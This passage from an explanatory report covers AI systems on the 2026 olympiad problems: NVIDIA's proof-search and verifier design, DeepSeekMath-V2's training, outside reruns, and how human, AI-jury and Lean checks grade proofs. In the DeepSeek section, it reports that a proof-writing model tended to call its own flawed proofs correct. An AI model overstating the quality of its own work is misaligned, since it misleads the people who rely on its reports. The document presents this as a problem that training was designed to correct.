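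Moshkov and colleagues tolerated the rejection of some correct proofs because accepting a flawed proof does more harm. If the system accepts a flawed proof, it stops looking for a better one. If it rejects a correct proof, the proof keeps its high average score and stays in the pool, where the system can improve it or still submit it.

When no draft passes, the system ranks all the proofs it has written for the problem so far and picks up to 16 of the best. It sends each one to all three models, together with up to eight of the critiques, and each model writes four new versions. This produces up to 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 rewrites, which go through the same 16 judgments and join the pool. The system does this up to seven times after the first round. At most, it writes 384 + 7 × 192 = 1,728 proofs of a single problem and collects more than 27,000 judgments on them.

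A model stops writing once one of its own proofs has passed, but the other two continue until the end of the round, so the search can finish with up to three accepted proofs, one from each model. To choose between them, each model marks every accepted proof 16 times on the olympiad's scale from 0 to 7, which gives 48 marks per proof. The system submits the proof with the highest average and breaks ties in favour of the shorter one.

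The final marking uses a different prompt from the one used in the search. The judge first decides, from the problem alone, which steps a complete solution must establish, and divides 7 points among them. At least 4 points must go to the main idea and the critical steps. This method is closer to how an olympiad marker works than the three-level score, which is mainly meant to guide the rewriting.

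### The training design of DeepSeekMath-V2

Much of this search, and most of the training behind it, derives from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in the usual way of training models for mathematics, which rewards a correct final answer. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and many olympiad problems have no number to check. DeepSeek released the model in November 2025 with open weights and 685 billion parameters (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*).

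DeepSeek trained the verifier first. It collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to predict these scores. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's, so scoring a proof 0.5 when the expert had given it 0 produced a reward of 0.5.

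This still let a verifier give a flawed proof the correct low score but justify it with an error that wasn't there. A model that tried to repair the proof would then waste effort on a nonexistent error. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the errors in a critique exist and whether they justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. On a held-out set of proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

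Next came the model that writes the proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. Here Shao and colleagues ran into another difficulty. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They responded by paying for honesty as well:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score) × (quality of its self-criticism).

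The accuracy is again 1 minus the distance between two scores, this time the model's own and the verifier's. If the self-criticism gets the full quality rating of 1, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that fails to prove the statement does better if it admits the failure, and better still if it finds and fixes the error before answering. DeepSeek wanted to train the second habit.

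As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up, which DeepSeek found a way to produce with little human work. If a single check has a 10% chance of finding a subtle gap, the chance that at least one of 30 independent checks finds it is about 96%. Some of the reported gaps will be false alarms, but the meta-verifier can identify these because deciding whether a reported gap is real is easier than finding one. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score as its label. If no criticism holds up, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to a human expert or discarded. In the last two cycles of training, this procedure replaced the human markers entirely.

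For the hardest problems, DeepSeek also ran a search much like the one NVIDIA later built. It started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. A single model wrote and checked the proofs. DeepSeek's own experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad.

### NVIDIA's two specialists

NVIDIA trained each specialist separately, starting from the general model. For the SFT model it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The examples came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, which worked through 15,879 hard problems from Art of Problem Solving. It wrote proofs, judged them and rewrote the failures up to three times, and it also judged the judgments. After filtering, Moshkov and colleagues had 414,890 examples:

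| Task in the example | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Repairing a proof | 67,971 | 16% |
| Checking a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Checking a critique | 52,016 | 13% |

About 70% of the examples teach the model to judge rather than to prove, which fits the contest system, where every draft needs 16 judgments. The examples are very long. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math SFT*, the model's Hugging Face page, gives a total of 39 billion tokens, or about 94,000 per example. The training ran on 512 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors.

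A much smaller model can be trained in a similar way with shorter examples. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* presents SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters and activates 3 billion of them. SU-01 was trained on about 340,000 examples of fewer than 8,000 tokens each, and then with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The early steps rewarded results that software could check, and the later ones rewarded whole proofs.

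NVIDIA's RL model learned from its own attempts instead of DeepSeek's texts. NVIDIA chose 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. It left out problems that the general model always or never solved, because a model learns little from them in this kind of training. The RL model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and a verifier's score was the reward. The training used 1,088 processors, about twice as many as the contest run, and 64 of them only judged proofs.

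The reward largely followed DeepSeek's design, except that NVIDIA set the weight of the proof to 1 and the weight of the self-assessment to 0. The RL model therefore got no extra reward for reporting its mistakes. This matters less here than in a system that relies on a model's assessment of its own answer, because NVIDIA's search sends every proof to a separate panel.

DeepSeek's openness allowed the American company, which competes with Huawei in chips, to build its olympiad entry on a Chinese training design and on texts from a Chinese model.

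### The result and its cost

The official graders gave full marks to the proofs for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and one point each to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The table shows these marks beside the students' medians from Cline. A GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour. The times run from the start of each day's session.

| Problem | NVIDIA's points | Student median | Round of submitted proof | Ready within | Tokens to proof | GPU-hours to proof | Tokens, whole run | GPU-hours, whole run |
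|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 76 min | 6 million | 12 | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 76 min | 227 million | 479 | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 min | 106 million | 241 | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 76 min | 20 million | 43 | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 76 min | 36 million | 77 | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100 min | 312 million | 613 | 650 million | 1,246 |
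| Total | 30 | 16 | | | 707 million | 1,464 | 2.31 billion | about 4,800 |

The total was one point above the gold cutoff of 29, so losing two more points would have turned gold into silver. Rewriting may have secured the gold. Of the proofs that earned full marks, only the one for Problem 2 came from the second round. Without that round, the system would have had to submit a first draft that its own judges had not accepted.

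Problem 2 also used by far the most tokens of the four solved problems, about 40 times as many as Problem 1. One likely reason is that the system had no drawing software, a tool that may have helped Huawei's agent on this problem.

The system found each of its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of the session, and the remaining hours added no points. The search on Problems 3 and 6 continued until the deadline and used more than half of the run's tokens. Under the system's rules, this means that no proof for either problem had received all 16 votes. The judges recognised that these proofs were incomplete, but their marks were still about two points too high in total.

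The four complete proofs, which earned 28 of the 30 points, took comparatively little compute to find, about 290 million tokens and 610 GPU-hours in total. The total for the run is much higher, partly because the system finishes a round even after it has found an acceptable proof. On Problem 1, it had the proof after 6 million tokens and then generated another 212 million while the other models completed their drafts.

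Repeating the run would still be a large undertaking for an outsider. NVIDIA recommends a server with eight of its B200 processors and about 1.5 terabytes of memory for each of the specialists at full precision. At the contest system's speed per processor, such a server would take 25 days to complete 4,800 GPU-hours. The submitted proofs are free to read, including the work on Problem 6 that the graders thought worth a single point.

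### Problem 6 after the deadline

The system produced the late proof of Problem 6 in the eighth round, the last it allows. The proof took another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours. The 16 judgments were again not unanimous, but the new proof scored higher than the one NVIDIA had submitted. Independent mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7. With those 4 points instead of the official 1, the total would have been 33.

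By then, the system had used about 1.7 times as much computation on the problem as it had by the deadline. A company that could do that much computation within one session might have had the proof in time. Extra processors alone would not be enough, though, because each round has to wait for the judgments from the previous round, and a single long proof takes a certain time to write however many chips are available.

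The proof submitted for Problem 3 came from the first round, and none of the later rewrites improved on it. This may be because rewriting starts from ideas already in the pool. It can fill a gap in a good argument, but if all the drafts share the same wrong approach, critiques may lead only to more careful versions of it, so the system's extra rounds can't be counted on to raise a score from 1 to 7.

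### Which parts of the system helped

Rerunning the full system was expensive, so Moshkov and colleagues tested its parts on 30 other problems. Twenty came from a new set of 200 that they had written with Titu Andreescu, a well-known author of olympiad problems, and ten from recent competitions. A jury of three models from other companies marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum of 210 points.

They wanted to know whether a fixed budget is better spent on more attempts from one model or on attempts from a second, different model. They compared pools of first-round drafts, using the RL model as the only judge:

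| Drafts per problem | Tokens for writing | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's points for the best-ranked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 from the RL model | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| 256 from the RL model | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 from the RL model, 64 from the SFT model | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 from each of the two | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |
| 128 from each of all three | 2.67 billion | 18 | 158 |

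Doubling the RL model's attempts added 4 points, while using the same number of tokens for 64 attempts from the SFT model added 24. The SFT model helped because it solved some problems that the RL model didn't, not because it was stronger. On its own, it scored only 127 points with 128 drafts per problem. Of the 18 problems with an accepted proof from either model, six had one from both, seven only from the RL model and five only from the SFT model. With twice as many attempts, the RL model solved just one of those five.

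The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 30 problems, and the RL model's extra drafts came from a separate run that may not have used the same eight prompts. A different model also doesn't always help. The general model added no accepted problems in the first round, and NVIDIA kept it mainly because its drafts gave the later rounds more variety.

Rewriting had an even larger effect. When the general model alone wrote, judged and rewrote its proofs, it had an accepted proof for 5 of the 30 problems after the first round and 23 after the eighth. The RL model went from 7 to 23. The three models together reached 24 after three rounds. At the end of the search, their best proofs earned 188 points, compared with 180 for the RL model alone, but they had used more computation. Their main advantage was speed, which is important in a 4.5-hour session.

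NVIDIA got comparable gains in programming contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a similar loop called GenCorrect. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, training raised a small Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291, and GenCorrect then raised it to 468, a slightly larger gain. A version of Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, above the best student's 498.27. A computer can test a program by running it, so feedback in programming is probably more reliable than a verifier's assessment of a proof.

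Several more elaborate versions of the mathematical search did not improve the results. In one, the models collected lessons from all the attempts at a problem and used them in every rewrite. This produced more accepted proofs in the early rounds but ended with 42 of 51 problems solved, compared with 44 for the simple method. In another, the models combined four different proofs into one instead of repairing a single proof. After one round, each method had solved 22 of 47 problems, and 21 of those were the same.

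NVIDIA also tried to save computation by judging each first draft 3 times instead of up to 64, and rewriting only the 32 most promising. To test this shortcut, it took problems that the normal search had solved by rewriting and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The shortcut would have discarded that draft in 44% of the cases. Human experts marked the finished proofs from 14 of these cases and found 13 fully correct. (The other problem had assumptions missing from its statement.) A first draft can evidently look quite bad and still lead to a correct proof, and NVIDIA decided to run the full set of judgments.

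## Outside testers' reruns of the 2026 problems

NVIDIA's official entry used about 4,800 hours of processor time and scored 30. After the problems were published, people outside the IMO gave them to models that anyone can pay to use, and some of these models scored 42 at a cost of $3 to $51. In these unofficial reruns, the tester sets the conditions and arranges the marking. The conditions vary so much that Kimi K3 got the equivalent of 28 points in one rerun and 42 in another.

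Deedy Das, the investor whose results AFP reported in July, tested seven models. Claude Fable 5 scored 42 in 2.5 hours for $51, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in 3.8 hours for $20. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, also scored 42, in 17.4 hours for $31. AxiomProver, an Axiom Math system that writes proofs in Lean, also scored 42, on solutions submitted separately.

Kimi K3 took almost twice the nine hours that the students had over two days. To finish under NVIDIA's limit of 4.5 hours per session, it would have had to work on several problems at once, and no problem could have taken longer than a session.

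### Claude Opus 5 without tools

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 had the simplest set-up. The *System Card* (2026) released with the model is dated 24 July, eight days after the students' second exam. The model's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so it could not have seen the problems in training. It had no tools, so it could not look up solutions, and no harness criticised or rewrote its drafts. The prompt asked for a rigorous, self-contained proof.

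Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, 24 in all. Another model wrote a marking guide for each problem, and Anthropic checked the guides against published solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, then judged every solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three judged it correct, and all 24 passed.

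Human experts also marked one solution per problem and gave each 7 points, which produced the total of 42. Anthropic had committed in advance to giving the experts the first solution in each packet, so it could not pick the best one. Only the three models graded the other 18 solutions.

A result of 24 out of 24 is stronger evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper. If Opus 5 solved such problems in 88% of its attempts on average, and the attempts were independent, it would get all 24 right at most 5% of the time, so its true success rate is probably higher. But even at 88%, its chance of solving all six problems on one paper would be less than half. The test is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 usually solves these problems, but weaker evidence that it would score 42 every time.

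The test also used very little computation for an olympiad system. Each solution, including the reasoning before it, had a limit of 256,000 tokens, or about 1.5 million for a complete paper. NVIDIA's entry generated about 1,500 times as many. When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it with the model set to think less, which produced one of the solutions. This probably affects the score very little, because the model got a second attempt only when the first was too long, not when a marker had found it wrong.

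The card does not give a price or a running time for the test.

### Eight models and what they cost

Cline's Ara Khan wanted to find the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. Cline gave eight models the problems in its own coding tool and instructed them to submit their strongest complete solution. The system prompt forbade internet use, and the models' only tool was for submitting a solution. Cline also checked the run records for signs of browsing.

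Two AI graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked the proofs from 0 to 7 without knowing which model had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. The graders also had reference solutions, some of them in Lean. Cline gives these results:

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | From full marks only | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | 42 | $3.23 |
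| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | 35 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 28 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | 21 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | 21 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | 21 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 7 | $0.23 |

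The second-to-last column counts only the problems on which a model got all 7 points. By that count, the three models with 30 points tie with GLM 5.2, since all four solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5. The 9-point difference between those three models and GLM 5.2 comes entirely from partial credit.

This matters for the post's main result, that DeepSeek V4 Flash won gold for 12 cents. The model is fairly small, with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and according to Cline it had no special training for olympiads. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, and would miss gold if a stricter marker took off 2 of the 9 points it received for incomplete proofs. This could realistically happen, because Moshkov and colleagues found that the AI judges of NVIDIA's entry overestimated two incomplete proofs by about 2 points in total.

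Cline also ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem. A total in the table can therefore combine Problem 2 from one run with Problem 6 from another, and may be higher than any single run achieved. Khan explains that the first round exposed faults in how Cline's software handled tool calls, and that the company wanted models to lose points only for their mathematics. That is a fair reason to repeat a failed run, but keeping the highest score on every problem also rewards luck unrelated to the software.

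The prices have a similar limitation, because they cover only the best runs and leave out the money spent on the others. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points in a run that cost 12 cents, but a user could not know beforehand which run would score that high. The total would probably still be small, since ten runs at that price would cost about $1.20, far less than one run of Fable 5.

Das's runs cost more than Cline's for each model they both tested, about three times as much for Fable 5 and about six times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in both tests. Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but 35 in Cline's, where it lost 3 points on Problem 2 and 4 on Problem 6. Das's longer run may have let Kimi K3 complete those proofs, though different markers could also explain part of the gap.

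### How much a harness adds

To measure the effect of the harness, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, kept the model the same and changed the software around it. They ran each of five models in its provider's web interface, in the provider's coding agent (such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code), and in AutoFyn, a harness that most of them had developed at the company SignalPilot Labs. The models' training had ended before the problems came out.

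AutoFyn works in rounds. In each round, a coordinating model sends out specialised agents to explore ideas, plan a proof, write it and review it. AutoFyn then discards the conversation and starts the next round from files on disk, which record what the agents have established, which approaches have failed and what to try next. Otherwise, old reasoning would accumulate over a long run, and a model easily loses track in it or keeps building on an early mistake.

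Between rounds, AutoFyn tries to refute the proofs by searching small and extreme cases for counterexamples and checking calculations with algebra software. These checks can expose a false claim but can't show that a proof is complete. For instance, a short search could easily miss the flaw in Xiang's tempting but wrong strategy for Problem 3.

After the runs had ended, a frontier model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. The scores for the three weaker models are averages of three runs:

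| Model | Gain from AutoFyn | Score in AutoFyn | Score in the provider's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 20.7 (Zcode) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 34.7 | 28.0 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.3 | 29.7 | 23.3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 (Codex) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 (Claude Code) |

GLM 5.2, the weakest model, gained the most. Its score rose from bronze level to gold level, and it passed Sonnet 5's, which had been higher when each model ran in its provider's agent. A ranking of models can therefore change with the harness, even with the same six problems and the same markers.

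The three weaker models failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, nine in the providers' agent harnesses and nine in AutoFyn. Incomplete proofs earned no points, so without Problem 3 they could score at most 35. Opus 4.8 came within a fraction of a point of that in AutoFyn, which had therefore recovered almost all the points the model had lost on the other five problems. NVIDIA's rounds of rewriting had also failed to help on Problem 3.

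Hasan and colleagues do not know which part of AutoFyn produced the gains. The harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to outside information and the number of agents, so a longer run in Claude Code might have closed some of the gap. The 2-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than the others because it does not come from averages over three runs. *Beyond the Model*, a companion study by Hasan, Dutta and Moon (2026), contains the web-interface scores, a detailed analysis of where the proofs fail, and an archive of every marked proof and audit.

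A second comparison required the proofs to be in Lean. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents HOA, a harness in which one agent writes a proof and another reviews it. The reviewer can't see the writer's reasoning or change the proof, which makes it harder to adopt the writer's mistakes or quietly repair them. The writer can look up lemmas from earlier, verified Lean proofs. A separate program checks that the proof establishes the given statement using only permitted assumptions.

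For the 2026 olympiad, they used Axiom Math's Lean versions of the six problems and counted a problem as solved only if Lean accepted the proof. They compared HOA with Codex running each model towards a fixed goal:

| Model | Solved in Codex | Solved in HOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

HOA helped Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had performed equally well without it. A harness that helps one model therefore does not necessarily help another of roughly similar strength.

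The harness matters much more when a model writes in Lean than when it writes ordinary prose. On 50 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for university students, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 3 acceptable Lean proofs when it answered directly, 46 in Codex and 50 in HOA. Kimi K3 wrote 1, 4 and 47. These results are provisional. A model that answers directly can't run Lean, so one misremembered name from Lean's library can make Lean reject an otherwise correct proof. By contrast, Opus 5 scored its 42 points in ordinary language without tools.

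Extra time did not make up for a weaker harness when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 up to 150 hours in each system on 100 harder Lean problems. With Codex, the model solved 34 in about 30 hours and then no more, whereas with HOA it kept finding proofs and reached 63. They suggest that without an outside review, the model kept trying the same method and making the same mistake.

### Why one model gets several scores

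Kimi K3's totals varied widely across the reruns. It scored 42 with Das and 35 with Cline, and it solved four problems in Codex and six in HOA. At 7 points each, four problems are worth 28 points, one short of gold.

Part of this spread comes from the marking. Olympiad markers give partial credit, but the Lean test counts only complete proofs. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 30 points from Cline's graders for three complete proofs and three partial ones. In the Lean test it solved four problems, which are worth 28 points, so its total was lower even though it completed more proofs.

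The number of attempts and the way the tester chooses among them also have a large effect on the score. Suppose a model always solves Problems 1, 4 and 5 and solves each of the other three in half of its attempts. Its chance of scoring 42 in a single run is 1 in 8. If the tester instead keeps the best mark from four attempts at each problem, the same model's chance rises to 82%.

NVIDIA also made many attempts for its official entry, but it had to choose one proof before anyone had marked them. Cline chose after the marking, so its models didn't have to identify their own best proof. Hasan and colleagues avoided this advantage for the three weaker models by averaging those models' runs, and Anthropic did so by deciding in advance which solutions the experts would mark.

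Cline warns that prompt changes, retries and problems at the company hosting an open-weight model can also shift a score. With only six problems, failing one lowers the score by up to 7 points, a sixth of the total. A gap of a few points between two reruns is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, unless the testers repeated both runs.

Two reruns can also give similar scores under different scoring methods. GLM 5.2 scored 21 with Cline, based on the best of several attempts at each problem and with partial credit allowed. It averaged 20.7 in Zcode under a stricter rule.

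### Comparing a rerun with an official 42

Official entries got one attempt, under a time limit, and were graded against the confidential marking scheme. Outside testers can fix a software fault and start again, as Cline did, and if they don't publish a rerun, no one else will know about it.

In later reruns, the model may also have access to a solution. Training data is a small concern for models finished before July. Internet access is a greater concern, since full solutions were available within a day of the second exam and Lean proofs followed. Anthropic ruled out online lookup by giving Opus 5 no tools. Cline relied on its restricted set of tools and an inspection of the records. Zhang and colleagues say there was no leakage in their olympiad tests, but acknowledge that they can't exclude contamination for closed models, whose training data is not fully documented.

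Marking is harder to reproduce than the other conditions. The testers had to write their own marking guides or do without them, and they disagreed about how to treat incomplete work. To address this in their own run of the 2026 problems, Leang and colleagues had Codex mark the proofs against several published solutions, including some by Kimi K3, and asked a former IMO medallist to mark the same proofs independently. The medallist had access to national teams' score predictions, which give some idea of how many points a partial solution would earn.

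These difficulties affect high scores less than middling ones. A total of 30 can depend on how many points a marker gives for three unfinished proofs. A total of 42 depends only on whether all six proofs are complete, which the reruns checked in several ways. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Cline's AI graders, the audits reviewed by medallists and the Lean checker all found six complete proofs, as did human experts for Opus 5. It would be surprising if official graders had found serious gaps in all of these papers, although they might have deducted a few points.

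It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the best commercial models could solve all six problems in July 2026, though none of these reruns has the standing of Huawei's or RedNote's official score. The reruns also can't establish which system is strongest, because a system that barely finishes all six proofs gets the same maximum score of 42 as one that would have solved six harder problems.

The reruns also provide information that Huawei and RedNote have not published. Anthropic reported how often Opus 5 succeeded, and Das and Cline reported the cost of the runs they counted. An outsider can use these figures to estimate what it would take to get a complete paper from GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't do the same for Celia's agent or dots-note-3.0.

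Claude Fable 5 got full marks from Das and in both of Hasan and colleagues' agent harnesses, but Cline's graders gave its best proof of Problem 3 a 6 out of 7. The proofs came from different runs, so the one that lost a point may have had a small gap that the others lacked. Cline's graders may also have been too strict, or the other markers too lenient.

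## Checking the proofs: human markers, AI graders and Lean

No answer key can settle whether Cline's AI graders were right to take a point off Claude Fable 5's proof of Problem 3. Human markers can read such a proof, language models can grade it, or a computer can check a version written in Lean. Each method can go wrong in both directions:

| Method | How a flawed proof can pass | How a complete proof can fail |
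|---|---|---|
| Human markers | The marker overlooks a gap | The marker misreads an untidy or unusual argument |
| AI graders | The graders overlook a gap, sometimes all of them the same one | A grader objects to a step that is fine |
| Lean | The formal statement differs from the problem | Nobody manages to write the proof in Lean |

### Human markers

Huawei's and RedNote's scores both come from human coordinators, who mark against a confidential scheme and compare their decisions. Experts can still disagree, especially about incomplete proofs. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 solutions containing planted errors. The problems came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with six proof problems and the same 7-point scale as the IMO. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions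 and were within one point of each other on 85%. They were at least three points apart on about three solutions.

Markers agree more easily on complete proofs. In a comment on the 2025 forum post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a former IMO team reserve wrote that grading is quick and very easy when a clean, accurate answer follows the expected proof. An unusual argument takes more care. RedNote's proof of Problem 3 may have been such a case, since one medallist said human contestants would struggle to think of the approach.

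Markers may also be stricter or more lenient if they know that AI wrote a proof. MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, submitted AI solutions to two university contests in 2025. The Putnam graders knew that the solutions came from AI, but not from which model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition didn't tell their graders that AI wrote the solutions, to avoid bias.

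The main drawback of human marking is how much work it takes. First Proof, a test of AI models on problems from mathematicians in many fields, paid experts to grade the answers. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on its team, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". NVIDIA's contest system can write more than 1,700 proofs of a single problem, far too many for people to mark during a contest.

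### How a model jury works

A single AI grader is cheap but often awards too many points, so MathArena used a jury of three models to mark AI solutions to the 2026 USAMO.

Before the marking, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues had to revise most of the schemes by hand, partly because some rejected small variations on a valid approach. Small flaws in the wording still misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with the human marks. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format, without changing the mathematics, so that presentation would influence the judges less.

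GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then each marked the proof from 0 to 7. They could run code to check calculations. The recommended procedure has two cases:

- If the three marks are within one point of each other, the lowest one counts.
- If they are further apart, each judge reads all three assessments and marks the proof again. The lowest of the new marks counts.

For example, marks of 7, 7 and 6 give a 6, while marks of 7, 7 and 3 lead to a second round. In that round, the first two judges may lower their marks to 3 or 4 if the third has found a real gap, or the third may withdraw the objection if it was mistaken.

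MathArena's own run used a threshold of two points because of a software bug, and Moshkov and colleagues also used two points when they adopted the procedure for NVIDIA. With that threshold, a proof marked 7, 7 and 5 immediately gets a 5, without any discussion among the judges of whether the objection behind the lower mark was right.

The table shows how the marks compared for three models' solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues give percentages, which are converted here to points out of 42:

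| Model that wrote the proofs | Human marks | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 24.7 | 27.8 |

The graders hardly differed on the almost perfect paper. On the weakest one, Gemini gave 8 points too many. It graded Opus's proofs more generously than its own, so favoring its own work can't fully explain this. GPT-5.4 alone did as well as the jury. Because the jury uses the lowest mark, its accuracy may come mostly from its strictest member.

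Some of the agreement between the jury and the human reviewers comes from the method itself. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations while checking the marks. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, and for these the reviewers assumed that the three judges together had found every flaw. If all three had missed a flaw, the comparison would count that as agreement.

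Taking the lowest mark also makes full marks harder to get. Suppose each judge wrongly takes a point off a complete proof 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. A paper with six complete proofs needs 18 marks of 7 to score 42, and the chance of getting all of them is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. Such a jury would give most flawless papers less than 42, so a 42 from it is fairly strong evidence that the proofs are complete.

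### NVIDIA's audit of 300 proofs

NVIDIA's contest system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments of it, eight from the SFT model and eight from the RL model, were favourable. To find out how often this rule was wrong, Moshkov and colleagues examined 300 proofs from a run of the system on their 30 test problems. These were all 25 proofs that the rule had accepted and 275 others with a range of verifier scores.

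Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) marked all 300 as a jury, and a proof counted as correct if it got 7 points. "Correct" in this audit therefore means correct in the opinion of other AI graders. The published percentages imply that 123 proofs were correct and 177 were flawed, which gives the counts below:

| Judges | Favourable judgments required | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted: correct / flawed |
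|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL and SFT models (contest rule) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 / 2 |
| RL and SFT models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 / 30 |
| RL and SFT models | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 / 45 |
| SFT model | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 / 8 |
| RL model | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 / 22 |
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 / 56 |

In the second row, a proof needs only 14 favourable judgments. This rule accepts 30 of the 177 flawed proofs (17.0%) and 50 of the 123 correct ones, rejecting the other 73 (59.4%). So 30 of the 80 accepted proofs are flawed, compared with 2 of 25 under the contest rule. Allowing two unfavourable judgments therefore adds 27 correct proofs and 28 flawed ones, which is too many flawed proofs for a system that stops searching once it accepts one.

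The choice of judges matters as well as the threshold, because a second judge helps only if it detects errors that the first one misses. The SFT model alone accepted eight flawed proofs. Adding the RL model's judgments removed six of them, whereas adding the general model's removed only two. When Moshkov and colleagues added the general model to the contest pair, it rejected only two more proofs, both correct.

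Of the two flawed proofs that the contest rule accepted, one got 6 points from the jury because of a minor slip in its logical wording, which a human marker might have ignored. The other got 0. It falsely assumed that rearranging columns would not change the problem, and a counterexample showed that its final answer was also wrong.

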